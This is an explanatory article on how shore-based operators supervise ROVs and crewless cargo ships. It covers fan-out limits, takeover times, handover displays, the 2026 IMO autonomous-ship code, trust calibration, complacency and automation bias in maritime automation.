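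Shore-based crews may have fewer options as well. When an ROV is on a crewless vessel or in a seabed garage, no technician is nearby to repair it, and pilots can use only the tools already there. In HRM's terms, more volatility and fewer options push pilots towards just-for-now mode. A seabed garage with a cable to land, however, avoids much of the communication problem.

Thieme and colleagues base their assessment on documents and nine interviews with 24 people whom their companies had chosen. Few were pilots, and the report recommends a separate study of pilots' experience. The report did not compare accident rates or inspection quality between ship and shore. SINTEF expects that easier access to ROVs could improve safety through more frequent inspections, but asks whether companies will use it for that or only to cut costs.

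If the link fails altogether, the ROV may hold its position or return to its garage by itself. This is also a switch between levels of autonomy, and it happens when the pilot can no longer see or correct the vehicle. When the link comes back, the pilot has to find out where the ROV is and what it has done, and only then take control. If the link does not come back, the company may have to send a ship to recover the vehicle.

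## Remote operation centres for crewless ships

A crewless cargo ship that loses its data link is harder to deal with than an ROV waiting in its garage on the seabed. The ship may be travelling at 18 knots near other ships, with nobody on board to keep a lookout. Operators in a remote operation centre are responsible for it, and their duties range from passively monitoring the ship to steering it directly, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). Designers also expect one person to supervise several ships at once, which a DP operator never has to do.

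### What changes when the operator goes ashore

An officer on the bridge can feel the deck shudder when the bow hits a wave too hard and hear the engine sound different under strain. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects remote operators to depend more on technology because they lack these physical cues. Designers can replace some of these cues. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that panoramic screens and spatial sound substantially improved operators' awareness at an experimental workstation.

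Local experience may be harder to replace. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes his great-grandfather, who captained a coastal steamer in the 1930s. He had to pass a cliff on the Swedish west coast where storm waves broke over shoals and bounced back off the rock. He knew that 40 to 50 metres from the cliff the waves cancelled each other out and left a strip of smooth water. Porathe asks whether software can store such knowledge once few people go to sea to acquire it.

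A delay of a second or two in the data link, which can spoil an ROV pilot's precise handling, hardly matters to a ship on the open sea. Losing the link completely is more serious, because a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. MUNIN, an early European research project on crewless ships, proposed that a ship should stop if it lost contact. Porathe, who worked on the project, now thinks the response should depend on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, a ship could carry on for a while. In the English Channel, it could leave the shipping lane and then anchor or hold its position.

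Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software in the centre and feeding it the same data as the original. If the link fails, the copy should keep making the same decisions for a time, so the operator can see what the ship is probably doing. The estimate soon goes out of date because the copy receives no data about new events, such as a fishing boat appearing after the break. The screen would have to make it obvious that the operator was watching a simulation.

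Most of the time the operator will have little to do. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) thinks a mature autonomous ship must control itself 99 per cent of the time. For a single ship, the other 1 per cent is about five minutes in an eight-hour shift.

Those five minutes may be unusually difficult. *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (Asplund and Ulfvengren, 2022) argues that if a fully autonomous ship cannot even bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked or misunderstood the hazard. The operator therefore faces a situation for which nobody designed the controls. The paper also applies Ashby's requisite variety to the controls. An emergency panel with fewer possible responses than the ship needs may leave the operator struggling with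 the panel as well as the ship. The argument covers rare emergencies better than routine handovers, because a designer may deliberately leave a task such as mooring to a person.

### What a remote centre needs in each performance mode

Koo and Utne (2025), in *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships*, tried to list what a remote centre needs to cope with such conditions. They combined high reliability management with resilience engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other safety researchers established in the 2000s. Hollnagel holds that a resilient system must be able to respond to events, monitor its own condition and surroundings, learn from experience, and anticipate what may happen.

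Resilience engineering and HRO theory both try to explain how complex systems stay safe. HRO researchers began by describing how people worked in organisations with good safety records. Resilience engineers, who came largely from human factors and system design, ask what any system must be able to do to stay safe, including one that nobody has built yet. Resilience is their central idea, but it is only one of Weick and Sutcliffe's five HRO principles. Resilience engineers pay particular attention to the small adjustments that make ordinary work succeed but sometimes combine to cause an accident. Their approach suits crewless shipping because no remote centre has a long enough record for HRO researchers to study.

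In November 2024 Koo and Utne searched the Scopus database for work on human factors in the remote operation or control of autonomous ships. They found 33 papers, excluded the conference papers, and analysed the remaining 15 journal articles. They identified factors in these articles that affect risk and human performance, and grouped them into 16 "resilience characteristics" under five headings: robustness (three), adaptability and flexibility (three), responding (three), recovery (two), and monitoring and anticipation (five). Situation awareness was the most common characteristic, supported by ten of the 15 articles. They then assigned characteristics to the four performance modes, assuming a crewless cargo ship.

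| Performance mode | Characteristics that Koo and Utne assign to it |
|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Situation awareness; vigilance; information management; flexible automation and interfaces |
| Just-in-time | Situation awareness; vigilance; information management; decision support; error mitigation; sharing out work and roles; managing workload and mental state |
| Just-for-now | Situation awareness; decision support; error mitigation; managing workload and mental state; flexible automation and interfaces; emergency management; adaptive training |
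| Just-this-way | Ergonomic design; system integration and coordination; transparency and diagnosis |

Some of this follows directly from the risks HRM lists for each mode. For example, vigilance in just-in-case mode counters complacency, and decision support in just-in-time mode counters misjudgement.

Other choices by Koo and Utne are harder to defend. They assign no mode to three characteristics: redundancy and reliability of the system, strategic risk management, and decision systems for recovery. Omitting redundancy is surprising because just-in-case mode consists largely of keeping reserves ready. They also treat just-this-way as a predictable setting with fixed procedures and assign emergency management to just-for-now. But just-this-way is Roe and Schulman's emergency mode, so a remote centre in that mode would need emergency management most.

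The allocation is Koo and Utne's own judgement. They acknowledge that it needs empirical testing and suggest that experts could help refine it. The number of articles behind a characteristic shows how much attention researchers have paid to it, not how much it improves safety. A proper test could, for example, put similar teams through the same simulated storm, some with decision support and some without, and compare how well they kept their ships safe.

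None of the 16 characteristics is about learning, one of the four abilities in resilience engineering. Koo and Utne suggest that learning may be implicit in characteristics such as adaptive training, or that the articles may concentrate on immediate operational needs. They recommend further research and mention near-miss analysis and incident reports as ways to learn. A centre that followed the current list could handle each disturbance well and still fail to notice that the same one kept recurring.

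### How many ships one person can supervise

MUNIN's planners imagined one operator monitoring up to six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy waters and probably only one during mooring. Each hour, an operator with six ships would actively check each one for five minutes and spend the other thirty minutes watching all of them.

Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. In its simplest form, it depends on two times:

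fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a ship can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each ship can go 55 minutes without attention and then needs five, the fan-out, or number of ships one operator can handle, is 55 ÷ 5 + 1 = 12. After attending to one ship, the operator spends five minutes on each of the other eleven and returns to the first just as its 55 minutes run out. By this measure, MUNIN's six ships would take up only half of the operator's time.

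The formula assumes that ships need attention one after another. If each of the twelve ships instead needed five minutes an hour at random moments, independently of the rest, two or more would need attention at once for about 26 per cent of the day. With six ships, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

A storm is much worse, because the ships no longer need help at unrelated times. If it reaches all twelve ships together and each needs five minutes of help, the last one waits 55 minutes. If every ship needs its help completed within ten minutes, one operator can help only two of them in time, so the centre needs six operators for a fleet that one person could manage in calm weather. A failed satellite or a faulty software update could also cause ships thousands of miles apart to need help at once.

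The formula is less misleading with better inputs. In the storm, a ship can go only five minutes without attention before it needs another five, so the fan-out is 5 ÷ 5 + 1 = 2. But a company that staffs for the average day will use the calm figures. The usual interaction time may also be too short because it leaves out the time spent switching between ships. If the operator needs two minutes to recall a ship's situation before starting on the problem, the interaction time rises from five minutes to seven, and the fan-out in calm weather falls from twelve to eight.

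A storm can therefore push an operator from just-in-case to just-for-now mode quickly. A centre could slow or reroute its ships before the storm arrives, or keep spare operators on call. It could also give each operator ships in different seas, so that one storm would not hit them all, but the operator would then have to track several unrelated traffic and weather situations, which would slow every switch between ships.

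*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports finding no published demonstration of one person supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. The paper presents software that recognises hazards at sea, intended partly to make such supervision possible, but evaluates it on one vessel.

### How long people need to take control

The most useful experiment on these questions comes from NTNU. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 people in charge of simulated ships and varied five conditions. Each participant dealt with two critical events. The automation detected the first and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves and take over.

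| Condition | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers and trained navigators | Both had useful skills; neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

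The drop in performance with three ships is a reason for caution about giving an operator six, although the experiment can't show whether performance already drops with two. The result for monitoring time offers limited reassurance, because thirty minutes is a small part of a watch and participants in an experiment expect something to happen. An operator who has gone six months without an emergency may react quite differently.

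Five conditions with two values each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. An experiment of this size can compare sixteen people with sixteen others on one condition at a time, but it reveals little about combinations. Decision support may help most when the operator has three ships and 20 seconds, but establishing that would take many more participants.

Other evidence suggests that 20 seconds is too short. Shyshova and colleagues tested takeovers on highly automated inland vessels in 2024. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, their first results suggest that people can need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios.

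In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain called this way resembles a supervisor alerted by an automated system, since the ship has been running without them and they must quickly find out what is wrong. On average, the captains thought they would need 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

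For the most stressful emergency they could recall, the captains estimated that they had an average of 8.1 minutes to act and needed an average of 3.1 minutes to take over. These averages are not enough to show that Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition is met, because it depends on the slowest takeover. Some captains said they might need as long as ten minutes in an emergency, which is more than the average time available.

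These figures come from memory, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a console operator does not have to make. But the captain finds a colleague there who can explain what has happened. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as fully effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. A remote operator whose ship has no crew would have to rely on those alarms and messages alone.

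### Porathe's display for a sudden handover

Porathe proposes a screen that would do part of that colleague's job. This "quickly getting into the loop" display would open automatically when a ship raised an alarm. It would show the situation at a glance, along with the software's interpretation of it and planned actions, and give the operator simple ways to intervene.

Suppose another ship is approaching from the left and ought to give way. An orange border marks the situation as a warning that needs no manual action yet. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and a second icon shows the weather, sea and visibility. A short text gives the collision rule that applies and the software's planned response. A shrinking pie chart shows the time left before the ship acts on this plan. The operator can let the plan go ahead, click on another route or take manual control.

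The countdown matters most because it determines what happens if nobody answers. Porathe argues that the software should never hand control to an unprepared person. It must always have a plan and carry it out unless the operator chooses otherwise. He cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the automation abruptly handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot.

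Porathe also wants the software to consult people before it takes certain drastic steps. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all its engines in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. According to Porathe, who drew on the investigators' interim report, the automation shut the engines down because low oil put them at risk of damage. The crew restarted them when the ship was about one ship's length from running aground. His display would have offered a button to postpone the shutdown, letting the crew risk the engines to save the ship. To use it well, they would have needed to know roughly how long the engines could run with so little oil.

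Porathe acknowledges that the idea's main weakness is that the software has to diagnose a problem correctly before it can choose what to show. If it misses the problem, no display appears, and if it misjudges the problem, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. A ready-made plan with a countdown may also tempt operators to trust the machine and let the clock run out without checking the plan. Because of pandemic restrictions, he developed the 2021 version without interviews or tests with operators. The 2023 paper is also conceptual. The display is a reasonable design to test, and the NTNU result on decision support gives some reason to expect that it would help.

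His other proposal, operator readiness levels, deals with the time before the alarm. Each level sets the longest time an operator may take to respond. An operator following one ship through a narrow channel might be ready within seconds, while another with six ships in mid-ocean might need several minutes. The ship's software would use the current level to determine how far in advance to alert the operator. Managers could also mix levels within a shift, so that nobody spent the whole day watching empty sea. A level is useful only if the software can predict trouble that far ahead, so it would not help with a sudden failure close to land.

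### Meaningful human control

An operator who has the legal right to stop a ship but learns of the danger ten seconds too late does not really control it. *Safety by Design* (2026), a book edited by Frøy Birte Bjørneseth, Stig Ole Johnsen and three others, discusses this problem in terms of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an article based on the book's second chapter, quotes Gunhild Sætren, another of the editors, who says such control "is not just a symbolic emergency button". She says it requires real authority, situation awareness, time, and a genuine ability to intervene.

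A designer can check a remote centre against this list. Authority means the operator may halt a ship without asking a manager responsible for delivering on schedule. Time means the ship warns the operator early enough for even the slowest operator to respond. The operator can intervene only if the link works and the ship still has an engine or anchor that responds. If any of these is missing, the operator will take the blame for an accident they could not have prevented.

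Johnsen argues that people must design this control from the start rather than hope it will appear when they need it. Jooyoung Park, a co-author of the chapter, adds that a display should help operators stay engaged during quiet periods as well as in an emergency. The chapter's model is aviation, in particular the airliner that lost both engines to a bird strike in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The example supports the case for long-term investment in training and cockpit design. It is less useful as a guide to remote supervision, because both pilots were already in the cockpit, fully alert and attending to only one aircraft, when the engines failed.

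### Rules and practice in late 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries can choose whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), and invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

Much of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* deals with the problems that researchers had raised. Its main provisions for remote centres and their staff are:

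- **Responsibility:** Every ship has one human master at any given time, who may work ashore unless there are people on board.
- **Oversight:** Operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control.
- **Handover:** Only one place may control a ship at a time. A new master must have time to understand the situation before taking responsibility.
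- **Connection:** The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If it becomes inadequate, the ship should if necessary enter a fallback state, a condition that its designers have planned and tested in advance.
- **Alerts:** An operator with several ships should see the alerts sorted by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.
- **Staff:** Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote work.

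The provisions match Sætren's conditions fairly closely, but they are often too general to settle a particular case. "Ample time" could mean 20 seconds to one company and five minutes to another. The Code allows a ship to have several fallback states, which is compatible with Porathe's distinction between mid-ocean and a busy channel. The NTNU experiment alone would not justify such a strict staffing rule, since gamers did as well in it as navigators. But the experiment tested short interventions, and a master also has to plan voyages, deal with other ships and organise help for people in distress.

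The Code's manning rules set no maximum number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff, and a centre with several ships also needs a plan for sharing out the watches, which every flag state concerned must approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may have to review the approval. When a ship raises an emergency alarm, dedicated operators should be able to take control of it until the emergency is over. This could considerably limit the number of ships per operator, because somebody else must then look after the operator's remaining ships. An authority could apply this provision by asking each centre how it would cover four simultaneous emergency alarms from different ships under its watch plan.

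IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships is limited, but that successful trials are increasing. In Norway, Massterly runs a centre in Horten for the cargo ship *Yara Birkeland* and two ferries that cross the Oslo Fjord for the grocery group Asko. When Porathe described the centre in 2023, the ferries crossed autonomously several times a day but still carried a bridge crew. Japan has used four ships and two centres in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 trials. Neither case comes close to testing whether one person can oversee six crewless ships.

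Detailed training rules will come later. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* sets out three steps: general provisions in the voluntary Code, then guidance while countries gain experience with it, and finally binding standards. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to add provisions on how people and automation work together. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that, before they qualify, operators prove their competence in simulator exercises that include faulty sensors, delayed links, several ships and emergency handovers. Researchers also have the least evidence about how well people perform in these conditions.

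IMO plans to adopt a binding code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Countries are to report their experience with the voluntary Code, but the committee ran out of time in May to decide what they should report. It put the question on its agenda for December 2026. If the reports include the number of ships per operator, how long people needed to take control, and the occasions when several ships needed help at once, IMO will have a basis for the staffing limits that the present Code leaves out.

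## When operators trust a machine too much or too little

A remote centre is safe only if its operators overrule the ship's software when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. People make both kinds of mistake at sea. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had failed, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground in 1995. People in the Royal Navy, by contrast, have underused various automated systems because they did not trust them, according to research that Lynch cites in her thesis on autonomous ships.

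### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or accepting a route without checking it. What people know about a machine shapes their beliefs about it, which in turn shape their trust. Trust then influences whether they intend to rely on the machine, and circumstances determine whether they can.

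An operator can rely on a machine without trusting it. Someone supervising six ships may distrust the collision-avoidance software but leave it running because nobody can steer six ships at once. An officer may also trust the autopilot but steer by hand because setting it up would take longer than the turn. People tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own ability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people may rely on a system to save time or to find out what it can do.

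A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what operators do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that several recent reviews criticise researchers for using people's own ratings to measure reliance. Even a good measure of reliance does not show whether the reliance was justified. Leaving a machine in charge 90 per cent of the time could be wise or reckless, depending on whether the machine was right at those times.

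Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, where people rely on the machine beyond its abilities, and distrust leads to disuse, where they reject help that would have been useful. Lee and See add two properties that are easily confused with calibration. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Specificity is whether the trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the machine as a whole.

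### Why one level of trust is not enough

Suppose a ship's navigation system makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time in open water but 70 per cent in a crowded harbour. The operator is right 85 per cent of the time in both. Of every 1,000 decisions, 800 arise in open water.

| Who decides | Errors in open water | Errors in harbour | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System everywhere | 40 | 60 | 100 |
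| Operator everywhere | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| System in open water, operator in harbour | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Overall, the system is right 90 per cent of the time. An operator who knows this and trusts the system exactly that much has perfectly calibrated trust, on average. But because 90 per cent is higher than the operator's own 85 per cent, the operator lets the system decide everywhere. This leads to twice as many errors as necessary in the harbour, where an error is most likely to end in a collision.

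On a ferry with half its decisions in harbour, the system's overall accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent. The operator now has reason to decide everything personally, but then makes three times as many errors in open water as the system would have made. Relying on the system becomes the better overall choice only when more than 60 per cent of decisions arise in open water. Whether the share is above or below 60 per cent, applying one level of trust everywhere leads to the wrong choice in either harbour or open water.

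### What operators of crewless vessels say about trust

People who work with crewless vessels make distinctions of this kind. One of Lynch's interviewees trusted a vessel to turn to port when ordered, but stopped trusting the information it sent back after its ship-identification system failed. Another said satellite positions in parts of the eastern Mediterranean could be up to a mile out, and described comparing the depth under the vessel with the depth on the chart, which tests one instrument without trusting or distrusting the whole ship.

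Lynch asked 11 operators and experts when they would trust such a vessel, what might damage that trust and what would repair it. She sorted their remarks by subject. What the displays showed came up most often (83 times), followed by the work of monitoring the system (80) and the state of the technology, such as positioning equipment (75). Remarks about the interviewees' own knowledge and experience were most often positive (49 per cent), compared with 23 per cent of remarks about the vessel, its displays and its surroundings.

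One operator said of navigating with these vessels, "I had no trust in it whatsoever". But Lynch's "negative" category includes remarks about relying too much as well as about lack of trust, so the percentages cannot show which is more common. Five of the 11 people interviewed had never operated such a vessel themselves, and two people who coded a sample of the remarks at first agreed on only 66 per cent of them. The interviews are more useful for learning what operators want to know, such as how old the information on the screen is.

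### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking a machine too little, as when an officer never compares the autopilot's heading with a second compass. Automation bias can mean following a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer turns the wrong way because the collision software recommended it, despite what the other ship's lights show. Researchers also use the term when someone misses a problem that a warning system failed to flag. The two terms overlap in practice because this second kind of automation bias can look exactly like complacency to an observer.

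The classic experiments on complacency are by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's success rate stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

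After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Another group, who only had to monitor, noticed failures very well whether or not the system's reliability varied. This suggests that people missed failures because other work drew their attention away from the machine. The result is discouraging for a remote centre where each ship competes with several others for an operator's attention, although a half-hour session with frequent failures is very different from a year with only one failure.

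In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and can affect teams as well as individuals. They thought attention was central to both problems. For example, someone may look at an instrument that contradicts the machine and still not take in what it shows.

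A more reliable machine can still be safer when its operators catch a smaller share of its failures. Suppose an improved system fails once in 1,000 voyages instead of once in 100, and the share of failures that operators catch drops from 80 to 30 per cent. Uncaught failures still fall from 2 to 0.7 per 1,000 voyages, but an owner who assumed that operators would go on catching 80 per cent would expect only 0.2.

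### How far the newer evidence applies to professionals

Much of the evidence on wrong advice comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely. The increase is relative, so if doctors would misjudge 20 cases in 100 without advice, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The paper also describes the evidence on time pressure as unclear and the evidence on inexperience and workload as inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

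A more important correction concerns who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used paid online volunteers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and could earn more by working fast. Three tested experts on work they really do, and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact counts are doubtful.)

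Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that experts are affected can still be true, but the effect may be smaller than laboratory results suggest when people know the work and care about the outcome. This is somewhat reassuring about a ship's officer weighing a recommended turn, who at least knows there is a decision to make. It is much less reassuring about an officer on a quiet watch, who may have no reason to think there is anything to decide as a fault slowly develops.

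### The compass that drifted

The widely repeated figure that 70 per cent of seafarers failed to react to a simple autopilot failure comes from *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), in which Chan and colleagues tested 60 people in a ship's bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. The study matches the last of four in Chan's doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024), which also included a survey of 100 people, 16 interviews and an earlier simulator study with 50 participants.

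The fault was in the gyrocompass, which the autopilot followed. Each participant kept watch for 30 minutes with the autopilot on, filling in routine paperwork while alarms unrelated to the fault sounded every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes the compass began to drift, turning the ship to port by one degree a minute. The main compass still showed the intended heading of 270 degrees, but a second compass and the electronic chart showed the actual heading. If nobody had reacted after another twelve and a half minutes, an alarm sounded because the ship had strayed too far from its track.

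Only 18 of the 60 recognised the fault and reacted, nine of them before the alarm. Eight switched the autopilot to the working compass. Chan and colleagues credited just three with a correct diagnosis, which also required asking for a test of the steering gear. Three more people wrote a fault in the logbook than reacted to it, so "failed to react" describes the others more accurately than "failed to notice".

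The 70 per cent figure averages two groups with very different results, so it depends on how many participants were in each. Just before the exercise, half of the participants watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, and the other half watched one about autopilots, radar and electronic charts. Half of the first group reacted to the fault, but only a tenth of the second did.

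Experience seems to have helped too. The article's percentages imply that 10 of the 15 qualified officers who watched the behavioural video reacted, as did 5 of the 15 cadets who watched it. Among those who watched the technical video, 3 of the 15 qualified officers and none of the 15 cadets reacted. Chan and colleagues conclude that training mattered more than rank, but the gap between qualified officers and cadets (13 against 5) was not much smaller than the gap between the two videos (15 against 3).

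Excessive trust is a less certain cause of the failures. Participants who reacted to the fault reported less trust in the automated systems they had trained with, but they also agreed more readily that they would trust the ship's automation when tired. Chan and colleagues call the trust answers contradictory and suggest that the wording of the questions may have confused people. Participants who missed the fault did slightly better on questions about the ship and its surroundings, though the difference was not statistically significant. Paperwork and irrelevant alarms may explain the failures as much as trust does.

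The study leaves little doubt that competent seafarers can miss a slow fault on a bridge with two sources of correct information. Chan and colleagues think the rate of missed faults could be even higher at sea, because people in a simulator expect something to happen. A real watch lasts at least four hours, but that also gives officers more time to find the fault, and they may have a colleague to hand over to.

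### Doubt or reliance

These results fit the HRO principle of preoccupation with failure, which holds that operators should keep doubting a system that has worked well so far. By this principle, an officer should confirm that a steady heading is correct. The experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues also fit the Berkeley group's warning that stable, routine work makes operators less vigilant.

But a supervisor of many machines can't doubt everything the machines do. If each of six ships makes 20 decisions an hour and each decision takes a minute to check, the operator has two hours of checking to do every hour. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", and putting one person in charge of a fleet makes direct observation impractical by design. Needless doubt also does harm where the machine is better than the person, as it is in open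 water in the example.

Checking a machine can distract operators from their task. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review that became part of Lynch's thesis, describes an airliner that hit the seawall in front of a runway at Boston in 1973. The crew were trying to interpret their automated flight director when they needed to watch their height, heading and speed.

Sceptical people do not necessarily monitor better. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a complacency scale to measure how far participants tended to trust automation in general. When the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. This explanation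 is untested, but the result is a reason to be wary of choosing naturally sceptical people to staff a control room.

HRO researchers could answer that they never meant doubt to be one person's state of mind. On an aircraft carrier, doubt means that other people repeat the settings and listen for a mistake. Extra people help, but they don't prevent every accident. Five people were in the ground control station when a British Watchkeeper drone crashed on landing in Wales in June 2018. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, compare what the crew did with what should have happened, and draw lessons about awareness, clear roles, training and screen design.

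Distinguishing trust from reliance is a better way to combine the two positions, because an organisation can require a check whether or not the operator feels any doubt. How often to check depends on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. A ship travelling at 12 knots with the drifting compass from Chan's experiment would be about 320 metres off its track after ten minutes and nearly six nautical miles off after an hour. Comparing the two compasses every hour might be enough in open sea, but near rocks even ten minutes between checks could be too long.

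If each ship needed a one-minute comparison every ten minutes, the fan-out formula would also limit an operator to ten ships, with no time for anything else. A schedule covers only faults that someone has thought of. People can also start ticking off regular checks without doing them carefully, so researchers have looked for other ways to keep trust in line with a machine's real ability.

### Showing how confident the machine is

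The most direct remedy is to tell operators when the machine is likely to be wrong. In the harbour example, a display that changed from 95 to 70 per cent at the harbour entrance would be enough for the operator to choose correctly in both places. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors, who used an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The instructors with the updated display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

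This is good evidence for specific trust, but a crew that accepted the drifting compass as correct would have reported high confidence even as the ship went off course.

Explaining the machine's reasoning does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper mainly about language models that use security software, summarises earlier research on people, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A message such as "turning because the ferry has right of way" helps an operator who can see the ferry, but may only reassure one who can't.

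The same paper reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. If there are two possible actions and the operator and the system make errors independently, an operator in the harbour example would disagree with the system in 36 per cent of decisions and be right in about 71 per cent of those cases. In open water they would disagree in about 18 per cent of decisions, and the system would usually be right. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look again, but not to overrule the machine automatically. Deciding first takes as long as doing the work by hand, so a supervisor of several ships could do it only for a few important decisions.

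### Practising with failures and working by hand

Trainers can also let operators experience the machine failing. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use an automatic aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Seeing a failure gives operators stronger evidence that the machine can be wrong than a lecture would, but the finding comes from a small laboratory study. Lynch also cites a 2023 study in which training in calibration and coordination influenced trust among operators of remotely piloted aircraft.

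Chan's results suggest that even a five-minute video about complacency may help. The test favoured the video, because participants began the exercise immediately after hearing that automation can mislead people. The study also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the behavioural video improved performance or the technical one worsened it by encouraging people to think about what the equipment can do. Chan and colleagues recommend testing people an hour, a day or a week after training. Until somebody does, a shipping company has little reason to expect that one training session will still work in the third month of quiet watches.

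Returning control to the operator from time to time has firmer support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that this can prevent complacency. The paper's computer model reproduces this effect, along with the difference between constant and variable reliability. Bainbridge recommended manual practice mainly to preserve skill, so the same practice could both preserve skill and prevent complacency.

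The timing of manual practice matters, though. In a simulator experiment by Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), Chinese and European participants navigated a coastal trading vessel along set routes in the Baltic. Using the autopilot and having a high workload each reduced their situation awareness, and the two effects added together. Steering by hand should therefore improve awareness, but giving operators the wheel when they are already busy could cancel the benefit. Practice is better done on a quiet stretch of open water, even though the machine steers best there and an operator in training will make more mistakes.

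On a fleet of crewless ships, only some of these remedies are practical for every ship at once. One operator can steer one ship by hand while a colleague watches the other five, and can practise handling failures on a simulator between watches. The simplest remedy for the drifting compass is a program that compares the two compasses every second and sounds an alarm when they disagree. The operator then doesn't have to check constantly for this fault, as long as they still respond to alarms.

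## When alarms stop working

An alarm on the drifting compass helps only if the officer on watch responds to it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends that every alarm be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alarm in this sense is a signal that someone must act soon to prevent harm. A message that a pump has started as planned may be useful, but it isn't an alarm, because no one has to act on it.

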